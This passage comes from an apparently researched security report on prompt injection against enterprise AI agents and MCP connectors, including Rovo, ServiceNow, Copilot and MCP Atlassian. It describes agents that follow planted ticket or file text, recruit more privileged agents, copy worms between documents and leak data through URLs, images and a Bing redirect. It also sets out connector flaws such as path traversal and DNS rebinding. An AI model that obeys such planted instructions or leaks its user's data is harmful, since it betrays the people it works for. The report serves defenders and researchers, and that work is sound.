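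Claude Desktop asked users to confirm each tool call by default, so the attack worked only if the user carelessly approved a call or had chosen "Always Allow", which Invariant believes many people do. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* adds that confirmation protects users only if they check every detail of the action, which becomes a burden when an agent makes many calls.

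The GitHub, Jira and Cursor attacks differ mainly in how far the agent's access extended beyond the place where the outsider could write. In Invariant's GitHub attack, the outsider could write in one repository, and the agent could read all of the user's repositories. In Cato's Jira attack, the outsider could write one ticket, and the agent could read the internal side of the service desk. In Zenity's Cursor attack, the outsider could also write a ticket, but the agent could read a programmer's files.

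Invariant concluded that the fault was not in the MCP server's code, so GitHub could not remove it with a patch. In August 2025, GitHub added a partial defence: its server began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for exposed secrets, such as access tokens, and blocking calls that contain them by default. GitHub (2025) acknowledged in *GitHub MCP Server* that the scan would not stop leaks of other data. It would probably not have stopped Invariant's attack, because the leaked data included a salary and a plan to move abroad, which do not look like access tokens.

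One user proposed letting the agent read only issues and comments by people who can change the repository's code. That would have blocked Invariant's attacker, but DevClass points out that it would also filter out many useful contributions. Public projects often have an issue tracker in order to get reports from strangers.

### How planted text reaches a second agent

Each attack so far has used one person's access, but an attack can use more people's access if the first agent passes the planted text on. Suppose the triage agent also keeps Confluence up to date, and it copies the hostile passage from the ticket into the page on failed exports. Confluence records the engineer as the editor, so the passage is now on an internal page and appears to come from a colleague. A week later a product manager asks an assistant about export problems, and the assistant reads the page. If it follows the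 passage, it does so with the product manager's permissions, and the attacker has used two employees' access by filing a single ticket.

One agent can pass the planted text to another within a single task or through something it saves. Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at the firm AppOmni, demonstrated an attack within a single task in ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for IT support and other internal services. Its AI product, Now Assist, lets agents find one another and share work. Many administrators don't realise that, by default, agents a company publishes to the same chat channel join the same team and are visible to one another.

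Costello set up two of ServiceNow's standard agents so that only an administrator could use them. One categorised support tickets and could read them. The other could read, create and change records. Costello then created an account that could file tickets but not read other people's, and used it to file a ticket. In that ticket, Costello planted instructions for any agent reading it to copy in the description from a different, restricted ticket, and to find another agent if it could not do this itself.

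When the administrator asked the first agent to categorise the ticket, it recruited the record-changing agent, which copied the restricted description into the attacker's ticket. The attacker owned that ticket and could read the description. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to send email containing data from other records. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout, but the attack needed the agents' tools to run without supervision. AppOmni sells a product that monitors for this kind of behaviour.

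AppOmni calls this "second-order prompt injection". Both agents worked for the same administrator, so the attack used only one person's permissions. The second agent had the tools to change tickets, which the first agent could only read. Limiting a triage agent's tools may therefore protect a company less than it expects if that agent can call on another with more tools.

In *Agent-to-Agent Worm Propagation in MCP-Based AI Systems*, a poster for the DEF CON 34 hacker conference, Yildirim and Kultekin tested what happens when a second agent finds text the first one has saved. Both agents have access to a shared channel. The first agent reads a hostile description of an MCP tool and writes a message into the channel, and the second reads that message later during its normal work. Yildirim and Kultekin counted a test as successful only if the second agent then made a tool call that its user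 had not intended. The attack succeeded in 21 of 26 tests (81%), and at least once in every channel they tried. Results varied with the model and with what else was in the model's context.

The tests ran in sandboxes, and the attack began with a hostile tool description, which is harder for an outsider to supply than a ticket. The poster lists Jira among the shared systems that agents commonly read and write, but not among the channels tested. The result supports the second half of the Confluence example, in which an agent obeys text that another agent has saved, but it does not show how often a ticket would get the first agent to save that text.

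The chain can continue beyond the second agent. In July 2026 the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy disclosed a version that copies itself through Microsoft's Copilot for Word. Willison (2026) writes that when someone uses a document with hidden instructions as source material for a new one, Copilot may follow the instructions, change the new document and copy the hidden text into it. The new document can then spread the instructions in the same way, even if the original no longer exists. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, the attack still worked after a patch from Microsoft and an upgrade to the model.

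People often reuse old Word documents and Confluence pages to write new ones, so planted text can spread even if each use has only a small chance of copying it. Suppose agents read an infected page 20 times, with a 5% chance each time that the agent follows the text and saves another copy. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one new copy is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The average number of new copies is 20 × 0.05 = 1. The number of infected pages tends to grow if this average is above one, and the spread eventually dies out if it is below one. These numbers are only illustrative, but planted text would probably spread more from a widely read support procedure than from a forgotten meeting note, because agents would read the procedure more often.

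Spreading the text also hides where it came from, as it did in Tenet's test with Sentry's Seer agent. An administrator who finds the passage in Confluence will see the engineer's name in the page history. Deleting the original ticket does not remove the copies.

### Whether this is a vulnerability

Companies whose products appear in these demonstrations have often replied that the software worked as intended. ServiceNow confirmed to Costello that the agents' behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the behaviour was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior", which the default settings allowed. In a note to customers about MCP's risks, Atlassian calls connecting an MCP client to its products a "customer-elected action" and recommends precautions such as human review and minimal access.

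There is a reasonable case for this position. Each application gave only the access its settings allowed. The attacker can reach only what the employee can reach, which in a well-run company may be a small part of the company's data. The customer also chooses which assistant to connect, which tools to enable and whether to require approval, and the software's maker cannot make those choices for every company. If each such combination counted as a vulnerability, almost every agent that reads email would have one, which would not help a security team decide what to fix first.

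In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued instead that the agent's design defeats the purpose of the permissions.

David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it has no firm boundary between instructions and data, so programmers can't fix it as they would an ordinary confused deputy. Designers should therefore assume the worst case, in which the attacker can use the agent's tools directly. In that case, giving a triage agent the engineer's access gives the same access to anyone who can file a ticket.

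David C relays a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it processes. After reading a customer's ticket, the triage agent could then do only what the customer can do. This would stop Cato's attack, but it would also stop the agent from searching Confluence, which is half of its job. The rule would also fail against a copied passage unless the system recorded that text under the engineer's name originally came from a customer.

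Whether permissions held also depends on what counts as permission. Surapani and colleagues distinguish holding a valid credential from having authority for a particular request. The engineer may read the unrelated Confluence page but asked the agent only to triage a ticket, so nobody with a right to the page asked for it. By that standard the authorisation did fail, and the applications did not detect the failure because they check whether the account has access, not whether the task requires it. This is the stronger argument. Knowing that permissions held helps a company work out how much an attacker could reach, but it does not show that the access was proper.

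In 2026 a researcher showed that a single click on a link could make Rovo leak a private API key from Confluence. The Hacker News (2026) stressed that the risk was to data the victim could already reach, and that nobody had shown a way around permissions across a whole tenant. Atlassian still fixed the flaw on its servers on 8 July, and the report earned a $6,000 bounty. Atlassian had a specific defect to repair, whereas support tickets have to include text written by strangers. That is why companies respond to attacks through tickets with advice rather than a patch, even though the victim loses the same data.

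How a company classifies an attack affects who deals with it. Security teams often use CVE lists to find out what to fix, and an attack that every vendor considers expected behaviour may never be listed. When several companies supply the parts, each can also easily pass responsibility to another. Cursor, in its reply to Zenity, warned users about the MCP servers they connect, while Atlassian warned customers in a note about the MCP clients they connect. Both warnings apply to a programmer who uses Cursor with Jira, but neither company controls the whole path from the ticket to the programmer's files.

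## How data leaves through the agent's own tools

After getting an agent to read a confidential page, an attacker still needs the agent to send the text somewhere the attacker can see it. In Cato's demonstration, the agent wrote the data into the attacker's own ticket. A company could prevent that by letting the agent read tickets but not answer them. The agent might still have other ways to send data out, including some that look like ordinary reading.

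### Six ways out

| Exit | How the data travels | Where the attacker finds it |
|---|---|---|
| A comment | The agent writes the data into a ticket, pull request or page | In the application, through an ordinary account or a public page |
| A web address | The agent adds the data to an address on the attacker's server and opens it | In the server's log |
| An image in the chat window | The agent's answer includes an image whose address contains the data, and the user's browser loads it | In the server's log |
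| A link preview | The agent posts a link containing the data, and the receiving application opens it to prepare a preview | In the server's log |
| A browsing sub-agent | The agent passes the data to a second agent that visits websites | In the server's log, or in whatever the sub-agent posts |
| A connected service | The agent sends an email, shares a file or posts in a channel | In the mailbox, file or channel |

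A web address names a server and a path on that server, and a program that opens the address sends the path to the server. The path can contain almost any text. If an agent adds an API key to an address on the attacker's server and opens it, the key appears in the server's log, even if no page exists there and the server returns an error. Apache, a widely used web server, accepts a request line of about 8,000 characters by default, which is enough for roughly a thousand words. An agent can send more by opening several addresses.

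An image can carry data in the same way without a tool call. Models usually format their answers in Markdown, which can represent an image as a short line of text containing its address. When the chat window displays the answer, the browser requests the image without a click from the user. With a link preview, the request comes from the application where the agent posts the link. Slack, for example, opens a linked page to show its title and a picture below the message. *RovoBlast* (2026), an account of an attack on Rovo by the data security firm Varonis, lists link previews among the possible ways for data to leave but doesn't include a test of one.

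A browsing sub-agent, a second agent that the first one uses for research, can visit a series of websites by itself, so the first agent only has to include the data in the assignment. Connected services offer the widest variety of ways to send data out. Besides sending mail or sharing files, an agent may be able to trigger a webhook, an automatic message from one application to another. Atlassian's MCP server can also open a Confluence page to anyone who has its link. The agent then only has to get the link to the attacker.

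Companies often require approval for tool calls that change something, such as posting a comment or sending an email. Opening a web page changes nothing in the company's own systems, so Cato's advice to block or flag calls that create, add or edit something wouldn't stop data from leaving in a web address. The company's network monitoring may also miss the request, because Rovo runs in Atlassian's cloud and the pages it opens from there don't pass through the customer's firewall. An image, by contrast, loads from the employee's own browser, where the company has a better chance of noticing the request.

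### A planted file and a web address

On 5 August 2026 the AI security firm PromptArmor reported in *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* that Rovo would leak data through a web address. In the report's example, an employee wants to tidy up a set of Jira tickets and uploads a document called "Backlog Guide", which someone might find online and which contains hidden planted text.

The employee then asks Rovo to organise the tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, as the task requires. Following the planted text, it also adds what it finds to an address on the attacker's website and opens that address with its URL retrieval tool, without asking the employee for approval. The attacker can then read the tickets and Confluence documents in the website's server log. Rovo also completes the task, so an employee who reopens the chat later sees suggested changes to the tickets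 and no sign of the leak.

PromptArmor blames the retrieval tool, which did not block addresses that the agent had just composed. A stricter tool could open only complete addresses that the agent had received from elsewhere, which would have stopped Rovo from adding ticket text to one. But if the tool accepted addresses from documents, text planted by an attacker could still list 64 addresses and assign a character to each. Each request would then carry log₂ 64 = 6 bits, enough for one letter or digit. Stealing a long document this way would take thousands of requests, but a 40-character key would take only 40.

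PromptArmor writes that the planted text could come from a support ticket, a web page or a connected service instead of a file, and that Rovo could also leak data from connected services. Both are plausible, because the retrieval tool opens the address regardless of where the instructions or the data came from. But the firm demonstrated the attack only with a file and with data from Jira and Confluence, and it doesn't report how often the attack failed. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors the AI products companies buy.

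The result contradicted advice that Atlassian's customers had received in April. Someone in the company's online community had asked whether hidden instructions in a file could trick Rovo into ignoring its safety rules. Colon (2026), a community volunteer and not an Atlassian employee, answered no in *Can Rovo Be Tricked by Malicious Files?*, reasoning that Rovo treats a file's contents as data and that they cannot override its system instructions. The answer also relied on Rovo's permission checks, which held in PromptArmor's test but, as in Cato's, did not prevent the leak.

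### Why turning off web search did not help

The attack worked even when an administrator had turned off web search for the whole organisation. Web research involves two tools, one that queries a search engine and one that opens pages from the results. According to PromptArmor, the setting did not remove the tool that opens pages. The attack uses that tool and does not need search, because the planted text already gives Rovo the address.

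Turning off search still helps somewhat by making Rovo less likely to read text planted on a public website. It does less to prevent data leaks, because a search query goes to the search engine, where an attacker would not normally see it. When Rovo opens a page on an attacker's server, the request goes straight to that server.

Customers had reason to expect that disabling web search would stop their agents from contacting outside websites. An Atlassian employee told Dring (2025), in *Rovo web search agent*, that the company began rolling out web search in mid-October 2025. Atlassian extended it to customer-built agents in February 2026. Its *Bring the power of the Web to your Rovo Agents* says these agents "stay strictly internal" if an administrator has disabled web search. PromptArmor's example used Rovo's chat window, not a customer-built agent, so it didn't test this promise directly,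 but the promise would not hold for any agent that kept the same retrieval tool.

Atlassian now documents a "Web access" switch, which controls whether Rovo can open public web pages, and a "Web search" switch, which controls whether it can search for them and works only when web access is on. By that description, turning off web access should block the route that PromptArmor used. The documentation doesn't say when Atlassian added this switch or whether it covers addresses that Rovo composes itself. The Hacker News found the same gap in August in Atlassian's description of the web search setting. An administrator could test the web access switch by turning it off, asking Rovo to open a page on a server the company controls, and looking for the request in the server's log.

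### What Atlassian said about the file attack

PromptArmor reported the attack to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. Two days later, Atlassian thanked the firm and gave it a case number. PromptArmor followed up on 4 June and 29 July but received no further reply. It published its article on 5 August, describing Rovo as still vulnerable.

Atlassian commented publicly a few days later, in SecurityWeek's *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian's Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data*, an article about Varonis's attack. A spokesperson said the company was helping customers set up "protective controls" and investing in additional solutions. The spokesperson also said an attack requires a user to give Rovo untrusted content, compared it to phishing, and advised customers to check that content comes from a trusted source. The statement does not mention a fix for the file attack, and Atlassian does not appear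 to have announced one since.

The advice is sensible for a document from an unfamiliar website. It is less useful when a known supplier forwards a file that someone else has altered, because the employee cannot see the hidden text. It also does not work for a service desk, and neither does Cursor's advice to use only trusted content.

### RovoBlast

Varonis presented its own attack on Rovo, called RovoBlast, at the DEF CON hacker conference on 7 August, two days after PromptArmor's article. The attack begins with a link to Atlassian's own website. Rovo's chat page accepted a prompt through a field in its web address, rovoChatPrompt, and ran it as soon as the page opened. If an employee who was signed in to Atlassian clicked an attacker's link, Rovo followed the attacker's instructions with the employee's permissions. It showed no warning or any sign that the prompt had come from a link.

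The link's address normally contained an identifier for the employee's organisation. If an attacker left it blank, Atlassian would fill in the employee's default organisation, so the same link could work at many companies without the attacker knowing much about them.

Defences such as Microsoft's spotlighting would not have applied, because the outsider's words reached the model as the employee's own message. In January, Varonis had already reported the same weakness in the consumer version of Microsoft's Copilot, under the name Reprompt.

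To find out what an attacker could do with such a prompt, the researchers asked Rovo to list its data sources and tools. One tool was ResearchAgent, a sub-agent that can research many websites without further instructions. An attacker's prompt could tell Rovo to collect internal data and have ResearchAgent send it to an outside site. Doing this in one run gives Rovo fewer occasions to warn the user. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* that it also leaves an audit trail that looks like ordinary research.

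SecurityWeek reports three demonstrations that extracted Confluence pages, Jira tickets, and SharePoint content containing personal data. These are better evidence than Rovo's own list of its tools, which is weak because a model's description of its tools is sometimes wrong.

The bug report *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, which loacker submitted to Atlassian through the bounty company Bugcrowd, describes a prompt that told Rovo to find a piece of information, insert it into the address of an image on the attacker's server, and view the image. The data reached the server when Rovo requested the image. The report's example prompt sent only the victim's email address, but an attached video showed the theft of a private API key from a Confluence page. The same technique worked on Jira, and on SharePoint and Outlook data that Rovo reached through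 connectors.

Both descriptions could be accurate if ResearchAgent was the tool that requested the image, though neither confirms this. They also differ on how hard it was to get Rovo to comply. Varonis writes that the attack needed no jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training), but elsewhere writes that most of its tests needed "minimal to no" bypassing, which suggests that some needed a little. In the bug report, loacker writes that the prompt got past the model's guardrails because it was disguised as a request for help with a picture and didn't openly ask for secrets. The disguised request resembles the reworded tickets in Zenity's experiment with Cursor.

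Bugcrowd received the report on 4 November 2025. On 6 January 2026 the report was rated P2, the second-highest of Bugcrowd's five priority levels, and awarded a $6,000 bounty. Atlassian deployed a fix on 8 July, eight months after the report. According to loacker, who tested the fix, the links no longer make Rovo run an attacker's instructions automatically.

PromptArmor still described Rovo as vulnerable four weeks after the fix, which suggests that Atlassian had closed the link but left a way for data to get out. But PromptArmor doesn't give the date of its last test, and The Hacker News notes that neither disclosure specifies whether the July change affected planted files.

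### "Zero-click", "critical" and evidence of real attacks

PromptArmor calls its attack "zero-click", but The Hacker News disputes the label because the victim must expose Rovo to the planted text and then ask it to do something. PromptArmor showed that after an employee makes an ordinary request, data can leave without the employee approving anything further. "Zero-click" would fit an attack on an automation that starts an agent whenever a ticket arrives, but PromptArmor did not demonstrate one. "One-click" fairly describes RovoBlast if the employee is already signed in.

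SecurityWeek's headline calls RovoBlast "critical", although it was rated P2, one level below the top. PromptArmor's phrase "across an Atlassian tenant" could also mislead, because the file attack reaches only what the employee using Rovo can see.

Neither disclosure reports an attack on a real organisation, but The Hacker News cautions that this does not establish that none has occurred. As of 8 August, it had found neither flaw in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. This is weak evidence that the flaws have not been exploited, because the catalogue includes only flaws with a CVE number, and neither had one. Victims might also struggle to recognise an attack, since the chat history in PromptArmor's example looked normal afterwards.

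### SearchLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

An assistant can leak data even if it cannot open websites itself. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) describes an attack on the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, which finds information in an employee's email, calendar and company files. The attacker again put a prompt in a link, and Copilot ran it when the employee clicked. The prompt told Copilot to find an email and include in its answer an image whose address contained the email's subject line.

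Microsoft had two protections against this. The first wrapped Copilot's answer in a marker that makes the browser show any page code as plain text instead of loading images. But Microsoft added the marker only when the answer was complete, and the browser displayed it piece by piece as Copilot wrote it. By the time the marker arrived, the browser had already requested the image.

The second protection was a content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load images on that page. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was. Bing has a feature that fetches an image from a given address to analyse it. The attacker therefore used a Bing address that contained an address on the attacker's server, which in turn contained the subject line. When the browser loaded the Bing address, Bing contacted the attacker's server. The policy could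 not prevent this because it restricts only the browser.

A stolen email subject line can expose a sign-in code, because some services put codes there, as in Varonis's example. Varonis says the attack could also reach calendar entries and files in SharePoint and OneDrive. Microsoft rated the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, "critical", its highest severity rating, and has fixed it.

Varonis argues that each of the three weaknesses was necessary. Without the prompt in the link, the attacker could not have put an image in the answer. The image would not have loaded if the answer had been marked as plain text from the start, and the browser would have blocked the request if it had not gone through Bing. The weakness in Bing was server-side request forgery, a much older kind of flaw in which an attacker gets someone else's server to make a request. A security team might once have given low priority to such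 a flaw in an image search, since it exposed no private data by itself. It became more serious once an assistant with access to employees' mail could write addresses for Bing to fetch.

### What counts as a way to send data out

Varonis concludes from SearchLeak that these attacks do not always require direct internet access. A company using Willison's lethal trifecta to judge whether an agent is safe might check the agent's list of tools for the third part, a way to send data out. Copilot's search feature could have passed that check because it had no tool for contacting an outside server. Data could still leave through the software around it, Bing and the browser that displayed the answer.

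SearchLeak still fits the trifecta, since the attack combined private mail, an outsider's prompt and a route to the attacker's server, but this kind of route is harder to rule out. A company can read an agent's list of tools, but it may not know when the chat window loads images, which domains the page trusts, or which of those domains will fetch an address on request. Varonis advises security teams to check their own policies for trusted domains that do this. For a product like Copilot or Rovo, though, the supplier controls the page, so customers depend on the supplier to check.

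Varonis prefers to describe the attacks in three stages, "Enter, Evade, Escape", in which text becomes an instruction, the instruction gets past any controls, and the data leaves. The middle stage is useful because the trifecta leaves out controls such as Microsoft's late plain-text marker. But the trifecta is more helpful when a company is deciding what to connect, because it identifies a combination to avoid before anyone has found a particular attack.

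A triage agent that cannot open web pages, display images or trigger link previews can still put a confidential passage in a comment replying to a customer. The company could limit the agent to internal notes, which customers cannot see, but staff would then have to send every reply themselves.

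## Security flaws in the connecting software

Limiting a triage agent to internal notes works only if the connector enforces the limit. The connector in Cato's demonstration was sound. The planted text got the agent to misuse Atlassian's MCP server, but the server gave the agent only what the engineer could already open. Other connectors have flaws, such as a tool that will save a file anywhere on the computer when it should use a single folder.

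A security flaw in the connector makes planted text more dangerous. Text planted in a ticket may then also let the attacker get files from the computer that runs the connector, or take control of that computer. Some flaws let an attacker use the connector directly, without going through an agent.

### Two flaws in MCP Atlassian

In February 2026 Pluto Security, which sells protection for companies building with AI, reported two flaws in MCP Atlassian, the community server that many programmers run themselves. According to the firm's *MCPwnfluence*, the package had more than four million downloads and was present in almost every environment the firm explored.

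The first flaw, CVE-2026-27825, was in the tool that downloads Confluence attachments. The caller tells the tool where to save the file, and the server did not check the location. An attacker could therefore choose both a file's contents and where it was saved, which is enough to run code, as NVD's *CVE-2026-27825* explains. Computers run certain files automatically, for example when someone opens a terminal or a scheduled job is due. If an attacker writes commands into one of these files, the computer will run them the next time this happens, in some cases in less than a minute.

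The second flaw, CVE-2026-27826, was a server-side request forgery, like the weakness in Bing that SearchLeak used. MCP Atlassian can run in an HTTP mode, which lets programs reach it over a network. In this mode, a caller could tell the server which Jira or Confluence site to contact, and the server would contact any address it was given. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27826*, a server running on a cloud machine might fetch its own cloud credentials for the attacker.

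HTTP mode also had an unsafe default. The server accepted connections from every network the computer was on, without a login. Pluto combined this with the two flaws:

1. An attacker on the same network finds the open port and starts a session.
2. The attacker names their own machine as the Confluence site.
3. The attacker calls the download tool. The server fetches a supposed attachment from the attacker's machine and saves it where the computer will run it.
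4. The computer runs the attacker's commands.

The attacker could also call the upload tool to send files such as cloud keys from the server's computer to the attacker's machine. The second flaw made the attack much easier because the attacker no longer needed an Atlassian account or a malicious file in the company's Confluence.

The server must be in HTTP mode and running as root, meaning with full control of the system, before anyone on the local network can run code "on your machine as root", as Pluto's summary says they can. When a coding tool such as Cursor starts the server, the two programs normally exchange text directly, without an open port. A server shared by a whole team is a more likely target. In one of Pluto's scenarios, an attacker who has already broken into one program in a company's cloud network uses the server to reach others.

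### Which steps planted text could trigger

An outsider with no access to the network could still try to get an agent to make some of the same tool calls.

| Step | Must the attacker reach the server's port? | Could a steered agent do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Start a session without a login | Yes | It already has a session |
| Redirect the server to the attacker's machine | Yes | No, because the address is not among the arguments the model writes |
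| Save an attachment anywhere on the computer | Only if no agent makes the call | Yes, if the attacker's file is in Confluence |
| Upload a file from the computer | Only if no agent makes the call | Yes, to the company's own Jira or Confluence |
| Run the saved file | No | The computer does this by itself |

GCVE's *GHSA-XJGW-4WVW-RGM4* (2026), which reproduces GitHub's advisory on the first flaw, describes the attack in the third row. Instructions in a malicious Confluence page lead an agent to download an attachment to a location the attacker chooses, and the agent's call results in the attacker's code running. This is plausible because the location is an ordinary argument of the tool. But the attacker must first get the file into Confluence, which a stranger with only a service desk account normally can't do. Neither the advisory nor Pluto reports a test with an agent. Pluto preferred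 the network route because prompt injection "requires model cooperation".

The second flaw might also let an attacker plant text for an agent to read. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2621* (2026) warns that a redirected server would return the attacker's text to an agent as if it were Jira data. However, the redirection applies to the session in which the attacker supplied the address, and the advisory doesn't explain how an attacker would supply an address in a session used by someone else's agent.

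### Fixes that left gaps

Pluto submitted its detailed reports on 19 February, and the project's sole lead maintainer released version 0.17.0 five days later. The update restricted downloads to one folder and rejected addresses inside private networks. Some users remained exposed for longer because the copy on Docker Hub, a site that distributes ready-to-run software, was four months old. Docker updated it on 3 March. Pluto had seen no real attacks by the time it published.

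The new version did not restrict uploads, so the upload tool could still read any file the server could and attach it to a Confluence page. In July, GitLab's *GHSA-g5r6-gv6m-f5jv* (2026) listed an agent steered by prompt injection among the possible ways to exploit this. *CVE-2026-73498* (2026), a record from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, adds that the stolen data could include the server's Confluence API token. An attacker with the token could log in as its owner and would no longer need the agent, which is one reason to keep credentials where an agent's tools cannot read them.

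There is some evidence that a ticket can start this attack. *Mcp Atlassian* (2026), a page on the vulnerability-tracking site vuln.today, describes a confirmed attack in which text such as a malicious Jira ticket leads an agent to upload the credentials. The page mentions a demonstration video but gives no success rate.

The same page treats the upload flaw as nearly harmless when one person runs the server on their own computer, because the caller already owns the files. That reasoning assumes the caller is acting for the owner, but an agent following planted text is acting for an attacker. The flaw may add little risk for a coding agent, since Zenity showed that Cursor could already read files outside the project. It may matter more for a chat assistant connected only to Jira and Confluence, which might otherwise have no access to the computer's files.

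The tool's designers expected callers to attach files from their own computers, but on a shared server the tool looked for the files on the server's own disk, as GitLab's *GHSA-wm45-qh3g-v83f* (2026) explains. Francisco Rosales, who found the hidden-text attack on Azure DevOps, also reported this flaw. Version 0.22.0 turns off the upload tools for callers who connect over a network, according to SecureLayer7's *Arbitrary Server-Side File Read via Attachment Upload Path Traversal*.

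Attackers could also bypass the address check in version 0.17.0. The server looked up a website's numerical address, approved it, and then looked it up again when connecting. GitLab's *GHSA-489g-7rxv-6c8q* (2026) describes how an attacker who controls the website's name could give a public address for the first lookup and an internal one for the second, a trick called DNS rebinding. A safer design connects to the address it has already checked.

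By late September, vuln.today listed 34 CVEs for MCP Atlassian. At least a dozen describe the same upload problem, so the number exaggerates how many separate faults there were. But two of the others affected the settings that administrators use to limit an agent:

- A setting that disabled certain tools only removed them from the list that clients see. The server still ran them for a caller who knew their names.
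- A setting that restricted searches to chosen Jira projects or Confluence spaces gave way if the caller supplied a different restriction in the search itself.

The second flaw is particularly useful to an attacker because the model writes the search arguments. An attacker could probably use planted text to direct an agent to search a space the administrator had excluded, as long as the server's account had access to it. Version 0.22.0 fixes both flaws, according to vuln.today.

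### Data from other customers

A cloud service such as Jira or Asana stores many organisations' data on shared systems and gives each organisation a separate space, called a tenant. If a connector fails to keep tenants apart, an employee's permissions no longer limit what an agent can reach.

In 2025 Asana, which makes a work-management product that competes with Jira, confirmed that its MCP server had a flaw that could show users information from other organisations. It released the server on 1 May and discovered the flaw on 4 June. UpGuard (2025), a security firm, quotes Asana's notice to customers, which mentions projects, teams, tasks and other Asana objects. Asana took the server offline, fixed the code and began notifying customers on 16 June.

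No attacker was involved, and there is no indication that anyone viewed another company's data, but Asana asked customers to check the data they had obtained over MCP and delete anything that wasn't theirs. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* described the bug as "leaking data for a month", but Asana wrote only that the bug could have exposed information. That duration is also correct only if the bug was present from the server's release, which appears to be the case, according to UpGuard. A fault like this could also let instructions planted in one company's tasks reach another company's agent, because the agent would receive them along with the tasks.

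A more serious claim about Rovo appeared in September 2026, when a Reddit user called Story_Lost wrote that simple misconfigurations had made it possible to find and reach Rovo sessions belonging to other users and tenants, and to run code in them. The post, which OffSeq's *Critical Cross-user and Cross-tenant compromise in Atlassian Rovo* (2026) reproduces, links to a write-up called "So apparently Rovo has neighbors". It calls the finding "Critical" without naming who rated it, and doesn't specify whether the sessions belonged to real customers or test accounts, or whether Atlassian has fixed the fault.

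The only evidence for the claim is the finder's own account. OffSeq, a threat-tracking site, has published only a machine-generated analysis of the finder's post, and Atlassian does not appear to have responded publicly. If the claim is correct, the flaw differs from RovoBlast and PromptArmor's file attack, which reached only what the victim could already see. An attacker would not need to trick anyone at the target company, and careful permissions inside that company would not help.

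### Which flaws are common

MCP Atlassian's flaws resemble those in many other connectors. For *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, He, Patel and Wang (2026) searched the public CVE database for MCP flaws disclosed between January 2025 and February 2026. Most of the 119 results concerned other things abbreviated MCP, such as computer chips. After they removed these, along with duplicates and incomplete records, 24 confirmed vulnerabilities remained.

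| Type of flaw | Number | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 7 | An input adds its own commands to one the software runs |
| Path traversal | 5 | An input reaches files outside the permitted folder |
| Remote code execution | 4 | An attacker runs code by some other means |
| Unauthorised access | 2 | A caller does something without the required permission |
| DNS rebinding | 2 | A website reaches a service it should not be able to |
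| Other types | 4 | Various, including a password written into the code |

In 18 of the 24 cases, the software did not check an input properly. Eleven of the flaws were in MCP servers, eight in clients and five in the shared code that developers use to build both. Three critical flaws were in one server that Anthropic, the company that created MCP, made for the version-control program Git, so an official connector is not necessarily secure. An attacker could exploit at least one of these three by planting text that influenced what the agent wrote in a tool call.

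A DNS rebinding flaw in MCP's official TypeScript code let a malicious web page reach an MCP server running on the visitor's own computer. Blocking access from the rest of the network may therefore not protect a server that still accepts HTTP connections from the same machine.

Of the 24 flaws, 21 are rated critical or high in severity. He et al. caution that the sample is small and includes only publicly disclosed flaws. Researchers may also be more likely to request a CVE for a serious flaw than for a minor one. The snapshot ends just before the MCP Atlassian flaws were published.

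Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Unsafe by Flow*, looked for flaws that nobody had reported. Their program, MCP-BiFlow, reads a server's code without running it. It first works out which code runs when an agent calls each tool. It then traces data in two directions:

- **From the request to the server.** An argument in a tool call may end up in a command, a file path, a database query or a web address.
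- **From the server to the agent.** Text from outside, or sensitive internal data, may end up in what the tool returns.

The program traces each piece of data forwards from its source and backwards from the place where it could do harm, and keeps a path if the two traces meet. It discards paths that contain an effective check and passes unclear cases to a language model.

The team at Huazhong University of Science and Technology tested MCP-BiFlow on 32 known vulnerabilities, including CVE-2026-27825. It found 30, while the best of four existing tools found 11. The team then ran it on 15,452 public code repositories containing MCP servers. It produced 549 groups of possible flaws, from which human reviewers confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers. An attacker could run code through 111 of these paths.

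In one confirmed case, a text-editing server inserted a folder's path into a system command. The server checked that the path was complete but not whether it contained another command. An agent that copied a path from a hostile ticket could therefore run the attacker's command while appearing only to list a folder.

The 87 servers are about 0.6% of those examined, but this is a minimum. The reviewers confirmed only cases strong enough to report to the developers, and the program can miss code that chooses its tools while running. The count also leaves out servers that only pass a stranger's text to the model, the kind Zhang and colleagues measured, because all 118 paths end in a dangerous operation.

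MCP-BiFlow does not generally check for missing logins, faulty permission checks or unsafe deployment settings. It could find the unrestricted download in MCP Atlassian, but the open port was outside its scope. The request-forgery flaw would also be hard for it to find because, according to OSV, the fault was in code that handled requests before any tool ran. Finding a fault like Asana's would probably require a test in which someone signs in as one customer and tries to retrieve another's data.

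## How often agents obey planted text or leak data between tools

Most of the demonstrations described so far show that an attack worked at least once, and few of the firms behind them reported how often it failed. Six research teams published measurements in 2026. Five planted text for agents to read and calculated an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. The sixth measured how often agents carry secrets from one tool to another during ordinary work, with no attacker involved.

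### Secrets that agents copy without an attacker

Suppose the Confluence page on failed exports contains a password for the export server. The triage agent reads the page and includes the password in its reply to the customer, even though nobody has planted any text. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents make this kind of mistake.

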